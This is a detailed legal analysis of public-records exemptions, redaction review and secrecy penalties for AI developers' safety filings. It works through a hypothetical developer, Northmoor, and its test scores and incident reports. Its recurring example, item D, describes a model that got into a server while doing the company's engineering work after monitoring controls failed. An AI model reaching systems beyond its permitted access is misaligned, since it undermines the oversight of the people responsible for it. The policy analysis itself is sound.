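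The Supreme Court held that Chrysler could not sue under FOIA, because FOIA gives companies no right to block disclosure. It also could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authorization. But Chrysler could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies. The court could set the decision aside as unlawful if the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

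Northmoor would have to use the same route. The court would normally review the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided, so the company's written objections matter a good deal. If Northmoor had written only that release would be "harmful", it could not easily add a detailed explanation in court.

The Trade Secrets Act also limits an agency's freedom to publish exempt material. The appeals court in Washington held in CNA Financial v. Donovan (1987) that the act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. If an agency finds that Exemption 4 protects a passage, it usually cannot choose to publish that passage unless another law authorizes publication. Argus Leader widened Exemption 4, so it probably also narrowed what agencies may publish on their own initiative. Agencies can still release material that is exempt for other reasons, such as an internal memo without company secrets.

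A regulation can sometimes provide the missing authorization. Under Chrysler, Congress must have given the agency power to make such a rule, and the agency must follow the proper procedure, which usually includes public comment. Under section 3 of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could make rules, after public comment, on the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for publications and reports. That power might support a standard form for incident reports, but it is a weak basis for a rule allowing officials to publish what companies regard as confidential. A developer would probably challenge such a rule. An express power to publish safety findings would avoid the dispute.

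### Exemption 3 and section 5(r)

Congress can also protect a class of documents by statute, because Exemption 3 covers material that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of material to withhold. Any statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also specifically cite the exemption's paragraph in FOIA, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3). This requirement makes it harder for legislators to add a secrecy clause to a long bill unnoticed.

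Section 5(r) of the FRONTIER Act exempts "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" that the Under Secretary receives under section 5. It identifies particular types of material, so it meets that part of the test. But it exempts them from disclosure under "section 552 of title 5" without mentioning paragraph (b)(3), so on a literal reading it fails the 2009 rule.

Two appeals courts enforced that rule in 2020, in cases brought by Everytown for Gun Safety and the Center for Investigative Reporting. They held that a 2012 spending provision restricting the release of gun-tracing data did not qualify under Exemption 3 because it lacked the required citation. A reporter seeking a verification report on Northmoor would rely on those decisions.

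The government could reasonably respond that the gun-data provision did not mention FOIA, whereas section 5(r) exists only to create an exemption from it. One Congress also cannot bind the next. The Supreme Court applied that principle in Dorsey v. United States (2012), a sentencing case, when it held that a later statute can depart from an earlier one's requirement of express wording if Congress's intention is clear enough. A court would probably give effect to section 5(r) on this basis, but a better citation would avoid the need for litigation.

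Congress drafted such a clause correctly in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which exempts companies' reports of cyberattacks under "section 552(b)(3)" and under state and local records laws. Section 5(r) does not mention state laws, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive verification reports. The bill's preemption clause would not override state records laws, because it concerns obligations on AI developers and those laws bind public bodies. A reporter who could not get a report from the federal government could request it from the attorney general of the participating state with the weakest exemption.

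The federal exemption has a gap too. Section 5(r) covers material disclosed to the Under Secretary, but section 5(n) also gives the US Attorney General access to the unredacted report and supporting materials. If the Justice Department obtained test logs that the Under Secretary had never requested, section 5(r) would not clearly cover them.

Where section 5(r) is effective, it could also keep information that isn't secret from the public. Very large developers would have to publish each verification report with redactions, so the exemption mainly affects the redacted passages. If Northmoor blacked out a paragraph showing that its safeguards had failed, section 5(j) would let certain federal and state officials, but not the public, ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction. A reporter could ordinarily request the full report under FOIA and have a judge decide whether an exemption covered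 the paragraph. Under section 5(r), the reporter would probably lose without anyone examining whether the paragraph contained a secret.

### Incident reports under section 4

As introduced, the bill does not exempt incident reports from FOIA as a class. The exemption in section 5(r) applies to material that the Under Secretary receives "pursuant to this section", but developers would submit incident reports under section 4, which has no FOIA clause. Section 4 also covers their summaries of risks from internal use, the unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions, and reports on models they deploy confidentially for security reasons.

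The need-to-know rule in section 4(g)(3) seems a weak basis for an exemption. It limits which personnel may see the reports, which could be read to imply that the public may not. But it does not cite Exemption 3, or even FOIA, so the argument for section 5(r) would not work here. Congress also wrote an exemption into section 5 but not section 4, which suggests that it meant to treat the two differently, though the omission may have been an oversight.

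The department would therefore have to apply Exemption 4 and the other general exemptions to each incident report. For item D, it would probably withhold the monitoring methods and release at least some of the basic facts. The treatment could also depend on how the department received the document. If a verification organization attached Northmoor's incident report to its assessment as supporting material, section 5(r) would protect that copy but not the identical one Northmoor submitted under section 4.

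Reading section 4 line by line informs the public better than a blanket exemption, but it gives developers less certainty. The results of risk assessments are simpler because section 4(d) would require a developer to publish them, with permitted redactions, when it deploys a new model. Once Northmoor had published the 31 percent score in item C, it could no longer claim that the score was confidential.

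Trahan's revised bill may change some of this. Lau and colleagues cite a report that it would expand incident reporting, which would increase the number of documents whose exemption is in question. The full text is needed to tell whether the bill also adds the missing citation to "(b)(3)".

### California's exemption and its power to share reports

SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act, in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, covers incident reports, developers' reports on risk from internal use, and reports from covered employees. Covered employees are broadly the staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks.

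The California exemption applies whether or not a report contains a trade secret, so the office could withhold all of item D, including the date. The federal argument over whether an incident is "commercial" does not arise under it.

The office may still be free to publish some reports, because the section's need-to-know rule covers only reports related to internal use. If a customer's copy of Northmoor's model had caused an incident, the section would not expressly prevent the office from publishing the report, though other law might, such as the state's protection of trade secrets. Item D happened inside the company, so the need-to-know rule would apply, and publishing the full report would be hard to reconcile with it.

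The exemption also refers to reports that developers and employees submit. If the office's engineers wrote their own memo concluding that Northmoor's controls had failed, the exemption would not clearly cover it, and California's constitution requires courts to interpret limits on public access narrowly. The office could still invoke the Public Records Act's general exemption, but it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

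Section 22757.13 also allows the office or the state Attorney General to send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The sender must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but this duty does not give Northmoor a veto. The clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, so it gives the office no express power to pass those on.

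A report may lose its California exemption when it is sent to another government body. If the office sends item D to the Commerce Department, the department's copy becomes a federal record subject to FOIA. The Public Records Act also doesn't cover the California Legislature. A separate statute governs the Legislature's records, and its exemptions would probably protect the report. An official who forwards a report should therefore check which records law binds the recipient, as well as whether the recipient can keep the report confidential.

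SB 53 could also bring incident reports under federal records law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then comply with that rule instead. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so Northmoor could report only to a federal agency, where its report would be less categorically protected from disclosure than in California.

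From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may be the public's most regular source of information about these incidents, though it will not name Northmoor.

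### New York and Illinois

Kodama and Chen note that New York's RAISE Act largely resembles SB 53, but this is only weak evidence that New York copied California's exemption. If the act has an express exemption, it would be effective, because the state's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold records that other statutes exempt.

Without such a clause, New York's general law would protect Northmoor less than California does. It exempts trade secrets and business information if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the competitive position of the business that supplied it. That is close to the test the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records in Argus Leader. New York's exemption also extends to information "derived from" what a business supplied, so it could cover a safety finding that officials based on Northmoor's file. But Northmoor would still need to show competitive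 injury, and embarrassment over the March 3 incident would not normally be enough. Separate exemptions cover information that could endanger someone's life or safety, which should protect item A.

The RAISE Act's oversight office is in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The department already keeps bank examination reports confidential under the state's Banking Law, but its head may publish them if this would serve justice and the public advantage. Those provisions were written for banks and would not automatically apply to AI developers, but they are a New York precedent for combining a strong secrecy rule with a public-interest override.

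The same uncertainty affects Illinois's SB 315, which Broadband Breakfast reports will require annual independent audits from 2028. If the act does not exempt developers' reports, the Illinois Freedom of Information Act will determine what the public can get. That law protects commercial information only if the company claimed confidentiality when supplying it and release would cause competitive harm. If a state agency held an audit report finding that Northmoor had ignored its own safety framework, the agency would have difficulty withholding that finding on this ground. The law separately exempts some security assessments and vulnerabilities.

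### Balancing tests in the EU

FOIA's Exemption 4 applies whether or not the public needs the information. Under the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, that need matters for some kinds of information but not for others. EU citizens, residents and companies registered in the EU can use the regulation to request documents from the European Commission, including the AI Office.

Under Article 4(1), the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defense or international relations, among other interests. This provision has no public-interest override, and it would cover item A if releasing it would undermine public security. Under Article 4(2), the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". Items B, C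 and D would mostly fall under this provision. If only part of a document is protected, the Commission must release the rest.

Northmoor would need to explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. In PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the release of a clinical study report because the drug company had not shown concretely how particular passages would damage it. But the courts let the Commission presume harm for some classes of document, such as cartel investigation files, without examining each one. If they extended that presumption to AI Office investigations, Northmoor would not have to explain why each part of item D was sensitive.

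The requester also has to be specific about the public interest. The Court of Justice held in LPN v Commission (2013) that a general appeal to transparency is not enough. A hospital association that wanted item D could make a stronger case by explaining that its members were about to install Northmoor's model on networks with similar servers than by arguing that citizens should know about AI.

Legislators can also decide in advance that the public interest in disclosing certain information overrides commercial interests. A 2006 EU regulation does this for information on emissions into the environment. In 2019 the EU's General Court relied on this rule when it annulled refusals to release studies of the weedkiller glyphosate. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for information on incidents or dangerous capabilities, so a requester has to show each time that the public interest outweighs commercial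 interests.

The duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaty does not automatically defeat a valid request. In Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission (2006), the General Court reasoned that professional secrecy does not cover information to which the public has a right of access. Article 78 of the AI Act would influence how the Commission assessed harm to Northmoor, but the Commission would still have to apply Article 4's tests to the request.

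### Balancing tests in the UK

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the AI Security Institute because the institute is part of a government department. Three of the Act's exemptions matter most for developers' submissions, and the role of the public interest differs among them.

Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose disclosure would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. It is a qualified exemption, so the institute may withhold the information only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and must disclose it if the two are equal.

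Section 41 covers information that the institute obtained from someone else and could not disclose without committing an actionable breach of confidence. The exemption is absolute, so the act's own balancing test does not apply. Officials must still consider the public interest, because English law allows it as a defense to breach of confidence, but breaking the confidence has to be justified. If the arguments were evenly balanced, the institute would therefore withhold item D under section 41, although it would release it under section 43.

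Section 41 would not normally cover the testing agreements. In Derry City Council v Information Commissioner (2006), a case about an airport's contract with Ryanair, the tribunal held that a contract between a public authority and a company was not information the authority had "obtained" from the company. Someone asking what the institute had promised Anthropic about secrecy could cite that decision, although section 43 might still protect particular terms. The institute's own test results are also not information obtained from a developer, except where they reveal what the developer supplied.

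Section 44 exempts information that another law forbids the authority to disclose. The exemption is absolute and contains no implied public interest test. The institute has no statutory duty of secrecy comparable to the one in section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, so it will seldom be able to rely on section 44. If Parliament imposed such a duty, the institute could refuse most requests for developers' submissions under section 44 without weighing the public interest.

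Adding gateways would not fully solve this problem. In Ofcom v Morrissey (2011), the Upper Tribunal held that the information tribunals could not review whether a regulator had acted reasonably in declining to use a gateway. An AI regulator with the power to publish item D could therefore decide not to, then refuse a request for it on the ground that the law prohibited disclosure. A requester would have to challenge that decision by judicial review, which is slower and more expensive than a complaint to the Information Commissioner. To preserve the balancing test, Parliament would have to require the regulator to publish certain safety findings or exclude them from the secrecy duty.

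## Confidentiality labels and redactions

A confidentiality label is a marking or redaction that a submitter uses to claim that particular information should be kept secret. It notifies officials of the company's objection, so an official who forwards a marked page cannot easily claim not to have known. It also records when the company made the claim, which helps if the company later has to prove it treated the information as secret.

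Under the Commerce Department's FOIA rules, a company should mark the passages it thinks Exemption 4 protects, and a good-faith marking normally entitles it to notice before the department releases them. The marking expires after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period.

But a label does not determine whether information qualifies for protection. If Northmoor, the invented developer, stamps "trade secret" on a method its engineers have already presented at a conference, the method is still not a trade secret. Some laws, such as Illinois's records law, require a label for protection, but none of the laws described so far treats a label as sufficient. Northmoor has also marked every page of its file, so the agency can learn very little from the labels about which passages would do damage if disclosed.

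When Northmoor labels a submission confidential, the agency still has the full text and can disagree with the label. But if Northmoor redacts a paragraph in a document it publishes on its website, the public cannot read that paragraph, and neither can officials unless the law gives them an unredacted copy.

Officials have their own markings, which don't indicate whether a company has claimed secrecy. In the United States the main one for unclassified material is "controlled unclassified information", or CUI. President Obama created the category in Executive Order 13556 in 2010 to replace more than 100 agency markings, such as "for official use only". It covers information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, including some proprietary information from companies. Staff who receive a CUI document must store it securely and share it only for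 a lawful government purpose.

Under the 2010 order, a CUI mark has no bearing on whether a disclosure law requires release, so a FOIA officer who wants to withhold a marked page must still find an exemption that applies. The agency might also put the mark on its own 29 percent score for Northmoor's model in the simulated break-ins. A reader who saw the mark there could not tell whether it protected Northmoor's secrets or the government's. The CUI program's rules let authorized holders of a document challenge its marking but give outsiders no such role.

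### Who may redact what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the House text of the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, both let developers redact the safety documents they must publish. The federal bill has separate rules for developers' own publications and compliance audits (section 4(f)) and for the reports that licensed verification organizations would write about the largest developers (section 5(m)).

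| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(f) | FRONTIER Act, section 5(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Trade secrets, "risk-prevention mechanisms", cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Trade secrets, "risk-prevention mechanisms", cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
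| Limit | Redactions must be "necessary" | No express test of necessity | Only as far as "reasonably necessary" |
| Public explanation | Character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Character and justification | Character and justification |
| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary |
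| Review | No procedure | No procedure, unless regulations add one | The Under Secretary, within 30 days of an official's request |

Under SB 53, Northmoor decides what to black out and writes its own justification, which it can shorten if a full one would reveal the secret. The state Attorney General could still sue by arguing that a redaction was not "necessary", and the five-year retention rule means the evidence should exist. But the Attorney General would first have to suspect a problem from a blacked-out passage and a sentence or two of explanation.

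A California developer may not need to redact much. Earlier drafts of SB 53 required a protocol describing "in specific detail" the testing procedures that a developer uses to assess catastrophic risks, according to digests of successive versions reproduced by CalMatters. The enacted law asks large developers to describe how they "approach" such matters and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Northmoor could leave an awkward detail out of a summary without having to mark or justify the omission.

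Both texts indirectly check redactions through their rules on misleading statements. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Section 4(e) of the federal bill would forbid it to knowingly "convey a false impression" about any subject that its report on a new model must cover. Both make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose Northmoor reported that it had tested its model for break-ins, blacked out the 31 percent score, and described the redaction as "details of training technique". That description would be false, though the redaction itself might be arguable.

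Section 4(f) would give the government more information than SB 53 does, but the bill does not say what the Under Secretary should do with the unredacted copies. Section 3(e) would let the Under Secretary make regulations on redaction procedures, including standards for justifications, so the agency could perhaps set up a review process, though the bill would not require one.

### The 30-day review

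Section 5(j)(2) contains the bill's only express procedure for disputing a redaction, and it applies only to verification organizations' reports. The developer publishes the report, which may contain criticism of the developer, and so decides first what the public may read. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general may ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider overbroad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to determine whether the redaction complies with section 5(m), and may inspect the unredacted report in camera (in private).

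The verification organization that wrote the report cannot request a review, even though it knows what was redacted. Journalists and hospitals cannot request one either. The clause also sets no deadline for requesting a review and gives the developer no express right to be heard.

The bill also does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction too broad. The developer must publish a copy "redacted consistent with" section 5(m), and faces the bill's daily penalties if it does not. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. A developer that lost a review would therefore have good reason to publish a corrected version, but an express power to order one would be simpler.

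Section 5(m) offers a way to avoid some of these disputes by allowing the public version to omit a confidential annex, as long as the developer describes and justifies the omission. A verification organization that expected a dispute could put working attacks and proprietary methods in the annex and write the body of its report for publication.

Representative Trahan's rewrite of the bill may change these rules, and it will probably give developers more to redact. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when a developer's AI systems do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). An honest disclosure of that work would come close to describing how the company trains its models.

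### Hattingh's argument

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), published two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, criticized the redaction clauses in that bill and in similar ones in New York, Michigan and Illinois. Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, accepts that the law should protect AI companies' valuable secrets, but he objects that the bills let a developer redact whatever it thinks necessary to protect a trade secret, even if the public version then no longer explains the risk.

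He argues that trade secrets could include training data, system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could qualify, if the company keeps it quiet and rivals would gain from knowing. On that view, Northmoor could try to claim its 31 percent score as a trade secret, although the score is also the most important safety fact in its file.

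Hattingh distinguishes improper redactions from redactions of real trade secrets that the public also needs to see. He imagines a new and very efficient testing procedure that a rival could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and nobody outside could then judge whether the test was any good. Stricter enforcement would not help, because the company has complied with the law.

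A company may also redact information that is only arguably a trade secret when it wants to withhold it for other reasons. Courts often don't decide whether information qualifies until someone sues, so the company's claim stands until then. Hattingh doubts that the annual auditors in the Illinois and Michigan bills would fix this, because the developer would choose the auditor, the auditor would have much more to check than redactions, and resolving a doubtful trade secret claim takes evidence and legal argument.

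His first remedy is a public-interest override. A developer could not redact information as a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the developer's protocols for managing them. Developers could still redact information for public safety or national security. Northmoor would have to publish the 31 percent score but could withhold item A, the working attack on the model's safeguards. It could also withhold most of item B, the training recipe, because readers can understand the danger without knowing the order in which the company used its data.

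His second remedy is a procedure. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would assess them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the company could respond and propose another way of giving the public the same information, and the revised document would then come out. Legislators could make review optional or compulsory, or give it to an independent body. Hattingh notes that companies already have to defend secrecy claims under several state fracking rules and under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, where members of the public can also petition for a challenge. (He does not name the federal statute, but the description fits the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.)

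Hattingh thinks the override matters more than the procedure because the law shapes what companies can reasonably expect to keep secret. Under Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data, those expectations help determine whether the government must pay for disclosing a trade secret. He concedes that without review, the override might not change what companies redact.

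The FRONTIER Act, drafted a year later, partly provides the second remedy but omits the first. The test in section 5(m) is whether a redaction is reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret, and it does not weigh that protection against the public's need for the information. Adding Hattingh's override clause would not be enough, because the bill also lets developers protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company that could not justify a redaction as a trade secret could relabel the same paragraph as a risk-prevention mechanism. The override would need to cover these mechanisms too, at least where the redaction hides the fact that one failed.

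### The cost of review

A developer could reply that review creates the danger that redaction is meant to prevent, because every reviewer is another person who can leak the text or lose a laptop. If all the developers send their unredacted documents to one office, an intelligence service that broke in would get all the passages that the companies thought too dangerous to publish. A mistaken release also cannot be undone, whereas the public can still read a wrongly withheld paragraph later.

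This is a strong objection to section 4(f), which would send complete copies to the government whether or not anyone doubted the redactions. The objection is stronger because neither the bill's need-to-know rule nor its FOIA exemption covers those copies. It is a weaker objection to government review in general, because an official could read a disputed page at Northmoor's offices and leave without a copy, or the agency could review only a sample and keep most documents out of its systems.

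The objection also depends on what the redaction covers. For item A, even one additional reader is a real risk. But an additional reader can do little harm with a sentence reporting that the model exceeded the company's own danger threshold, and it is hard to see why Northmoor alone should decide whether that sentence is secret.

### The chemicals law as a tested system

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the United States has tried both accepting companies' confidentiality claims unchecked and checking them. The act requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the chemicals they make or plan to make. For the first 40 years, a company could usually claim confidentiality without explaining why. The claim had no expiry date and stood unless the EPA challenged it.

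The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of the notices companies filed before making a new chemical contained information they claimed was confidential. The EPA lacked the staff to check these claims. An official told the auditors that the agency challenged about 14 claims a year, mostly about health and safety studies, and that companies withdrew nearly all of those claims.

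The figures show that unjustified claims could survive for years because nobody asked about them. In 2010 the EPA had to announce that it would generally reject claims for a chemical's name in certain safety reports if the name was already on its public list. But the figures do not show that nearly all claims were baseless. The EPA picked the claims that looked worst, and some companies may have given in because defending a claim cost more than the secret was worth. The 95 percent figure counts notices with at least one claim, and a company that has not yet launched a product often has something to hide from competitors.

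Congress rewrote section 14, the act's confidentiality section, in 2016. A company must now claim confidentiality when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. It must also give reasons for the claim, which the act calls substantiation, and a company official must certify that they are true. Some categories, such as customer names and details of manufacturing processes, generally need no substantiation.

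The EPA must review every claim that the specific identity of a chemical already on the market is confidential, and at least a quarter of the other confidentiality claims that need substantiation. It normally has 90 days to do so. If it rejects a claim, it must give reasons and wait 30 days before releasing the information, so that the company can go to court. If the EPA misses the deadline, the claim remains in effect.

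Most claims that need substantiation expire after ten years, unless the company justifies an extension. The earliest claims under the 2016 rules reached that limit in June 2026. The audit figures come from the old system, so they show much about what happens without review but don't measure how well the 2016 rules work.

The requirement on reverse engineering would be useful for AI. In Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington faulted the agency for not asking companies about reverse engineering. Once Northmoor has released its model, a rival can run its own break-in tests and get a similar score. Northmoor might be able to justify keeping the score secret before the release, but its claim would seem weak afterward.

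Section 14's secrecy duty does not cover health and safety studies, or their data, for chemicals on the market and many that are not yet on it. The EPA also cannot use Exemption 4 to refuse a request for the studies or data. Companies can still protect details that reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. However, the EPA must disclose even protected information if this is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

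An AI law could draw a similar line between test results and training methods, making Northmoor's score public but keeping its training recipe confidential. But copying the chemicals rule directly could require the release of item A, because Section 14's exceptions for studies protect manufacturing secrets, not instructions for a working attack. A report on a model's safeguards can help someone defeat them, while a study showing that a solvent damages the liver does not give a poisoner similar help. An AI version would therefore need a security exception that covers the attack instructions but not the fact that the safeguard failed.

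### A testing procedure, challenged and partly released

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has passed as introduced and Northmoor is large enough to need a verification organization. Six weeks before the launch, the organization delivers its report, which includes four pages on how Northmoor tests its model on simulated break-ins. Northmoor publishes the report on day 30 with those pages blacked out and the explanation "trade secret: proprietary evaluation methods". Readers can still see the 31 percent score but cannot tell what it means.

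On day 40 a state attorney general asks for a review. The Under Secretary reads the full pages in private and finds four kinds of information.

The first page describes the test's basic design. Northmoor used 200 simulated networks, switched off the model's safeguards, and counted a network as broken if the model took full control of it within eight hours. Many laboratories run tests like this, so the page contains no trade secret.

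The next passage explains the scoring. The model had ten attempts at each network, and a single success counted as a break-in. It broke into 62 of the 200 networks, which is the 31 percent. On first attempts alone it broke into 36, or 18 percent, below Northmoor's danger threshold of 20 percent. A hospital assessing the risk would want both numbers, since a real attacker can usually try again but may be caught the first time. A rival could not use any of this to build a better model. This passage should be made public too, and doing so might even help Northmoor.

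The third page describes a shortcut that cuts the cost of the test by nine-tenths. Northmoor saves the simulated network at several stages, starts copies of the model from each stage, and combines the results, instead of running most of the break-ins from beginning to end. A competitor could copy the idea after reading one sentence, so the trade secret claim is sound. The last page contains two working attacks on common server software, and the Under Secretary leaves it redacted to protect cybersecurity and public safety.

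The shortcut is hard to redact because readers who don't know about it cannot judge whether the 31 percent is reliable. As introduced, the bill would let Northmoor keep the whole page secret. Under Hattingh's procedure, the company could offer a substitute statement that it estimated part of the score by a proprietary method, and that the verification organization ran 50 of the networks in full and measured 30 percent. Readers could see from this rough check that the estimate is not wildly wrong, and rivals would learn very little. If an official decided that the substitute was too rough to inform the public reasonably, Hattingh's override would require Northmoor to reveal the shortcut.

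The Under Secretary has until day 70 to decide. Northmoor launches the model on day 42, so its customers could use it for four weeks before they learn how the company tested it.

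## Criminal penalties for disclosure and the position of whistleblowers

An official who has read Northmoor's blacked-out pages may think hospitals should see them before day 70, and may consider giving them to a reporter. In the United States, an official who did so could lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Whistleblower law might protect the official, but that depends largely on whether Congress or an agency wrote the secrecy rule.

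### The Trade Secrets Act

The *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. § 1905) is the general federal criminal law against leaking companies' information. It applies to officers and employees of the United States and its agencies. It also covers people acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain Justice Department agents in antitrust investigations, and private-company employees assigned to an agency under a federal exchange program.

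The act does not generally cover contractors. Section 1902, a nearby offense, punishes leaks of government crop information by any "person acting for or on behalf of the United States", but section 1905 uses such words only for the housing agency. If the Commerce Department hired a private firm to test Northmoor's model, the firm's engineer could therefore leak the training recipe (item B) without committing this offense, while a federal employee could not. Some outsiders do count as employees, such as a university researcher on loan to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

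The act also doesn't cover foreign testers or state officials, even officials who hold a copy of a federal report. Its wording ("being an officer or employee") probably also excludes someone who leaks after leaving the government. Other federal crimes cover some of these disclosures. Anyone who steals a trade secret for someone's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner, can be imprisoned for up to ten years. That would cover a state official who sold item B to a rival, but usually not one who told a reporter about the March 3 incident (item D).

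The act protects information that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus or finances, among other things. Item B clearly qualifies. Item D probably does too, because the model was doing Northmoor's engineering work when it got into the server. The information can come from a company's report or from "any examination or investigation", so the act may cover facts that government testers discover themselves. The UK's financial services law may not cover such facts, because it uses the narrower word "received".

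Read literally, the act would make it a crime to mention a company's identity. The federal appeals court in New Orleans narrowed it in United States v. Wallington (1989), in which a government employee who had used a confidential law enforcement database to get information for a friend argued that the act was overbroad. Nextgov's *What is the Trade Secrets Act?* (1996) recounts that the court read two further requirements into the act. According to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the information must be confidential and the defendant must have known that official policy, a regulation or a law forbade its disclosure. Northmoor's "confidential" stamp is some evidence of that knowledge, but a written agency policy on developers' files would be much better.

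Section 1905 applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law". Under Chrysler v. Brown, the authorization must come from a statute or valid regulation, so a supervisor's approval is not enough. However, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an official knew a disclosure was forbidden if a supervisor had approved it in writing. FOIA authorizes any release it requires. An official may still misjudge an exemption and release too much, but the Justice Department's guide indicates that prosecutors should not use section 1905 against someone who was trying in good faith to comply with FOIA.

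A conviction carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $100,000 under the general federal sentencing law, and mandatory removal from office.

### Offenses tied to particular submissions

Legislators can also make it a crime to disclose one particular kind of submission. Two American provisions and one British provision that do this differ from the Trade Secrets Act mostly in whom they bind.

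| | Who can commit it | Information | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal officers and employees, and a few others | Companies' secrets, operations and finances | Knowing that disclosure is forbidden | One year |
| Critical infrastructure law, 6 U.S.C. 673 | Federal officers and employees | Security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | Knowing | One year |
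| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Any person | Information obtained under section 705 that the president deems confidential or the supplier asks to keep confidential | Willful | One year |
| Financial Services and Markets Act, section 352 | Regulators, their staff and contractors, and anyone who gets the information from them | Information about anyone's business or other affairs, received for certain regulatory functions | None required, but there is a defense | Two years |

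Congress passed the critical infrastructure law in 2002 because it wanted companies to tell the new Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and networks. Its current text is in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024). A submission is voluntary only if the department did not use legal authority to compel it. The law could therefore protect item A, the working attack on Northmoor's safeguards, if Northmoor volunteered it to the department because the attack threatened hospital networks, and if the company requested protection in the required form. The law would not protect an incident report that Northmoor had to file with the Commerce Department.

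The Congressional Research Service noted that the committee version of the bill let federal employees disclose such information to Congress or its auditors, or to further a criminal investigation. Those exceptions remain in the law. The U.S. Code also authorizes the government to warn companies or the public about threats to critical infrastructure, provided it takes steps to protect the source and any proprietary details. This gives officials who issue such warnings express authority that the Trade Secrets Act alone does not provide.

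Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to provide information for national defense. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the act to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The secrecy duty attaches to information already obtained, so the revocation should not have freed anyone to disclose earlier reports. (Congress enacts section 705 for limited periods and has to keep renewing it.)

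As the U.S. Code prints it, section 705(d) protects whatever the supplier asks the government to treat as confidential. A confidentiality label therefore has far more effect than under the laws in the previous section. If Northmoor had stamped every page of a report under the 2023 order, a state official or contractor who willfully disclosed any page could have gone to prison, even if the page contained no secret. The president could lift the protection only by finding that withholding the information was contrary to the interest of the national defense, a test poorly suited to a danger to hospital patients.

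Section 352 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets the criminal penalty for breaching the confidentiality duty on British financial regulators. It also punishes people who receive information through a gateway and use it for a purpose the regulations forbid. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant knew the information was confidential. To escape conviction on that ground, defendants must prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect it was confidential, and that they took all reasonable precautions. An engineer who carelessly emailed Northmoor's file to the wrong address would be at more risk under such a law than under any of the American laws.

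National security secrecy laws only partly cover AI submissions. US federal law punishes some leaks of defense information with up to ten years in prison, which matters if testing is done in a classified environment. In Britain, section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offense for present or former civil servants and government contractors to disclose, without authority, information likely to lead to a crime. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute could fall under that section for publishing item A, but probably not for revealing the March 3 incident without technical detail.

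### Penalties in the AI laws themselves

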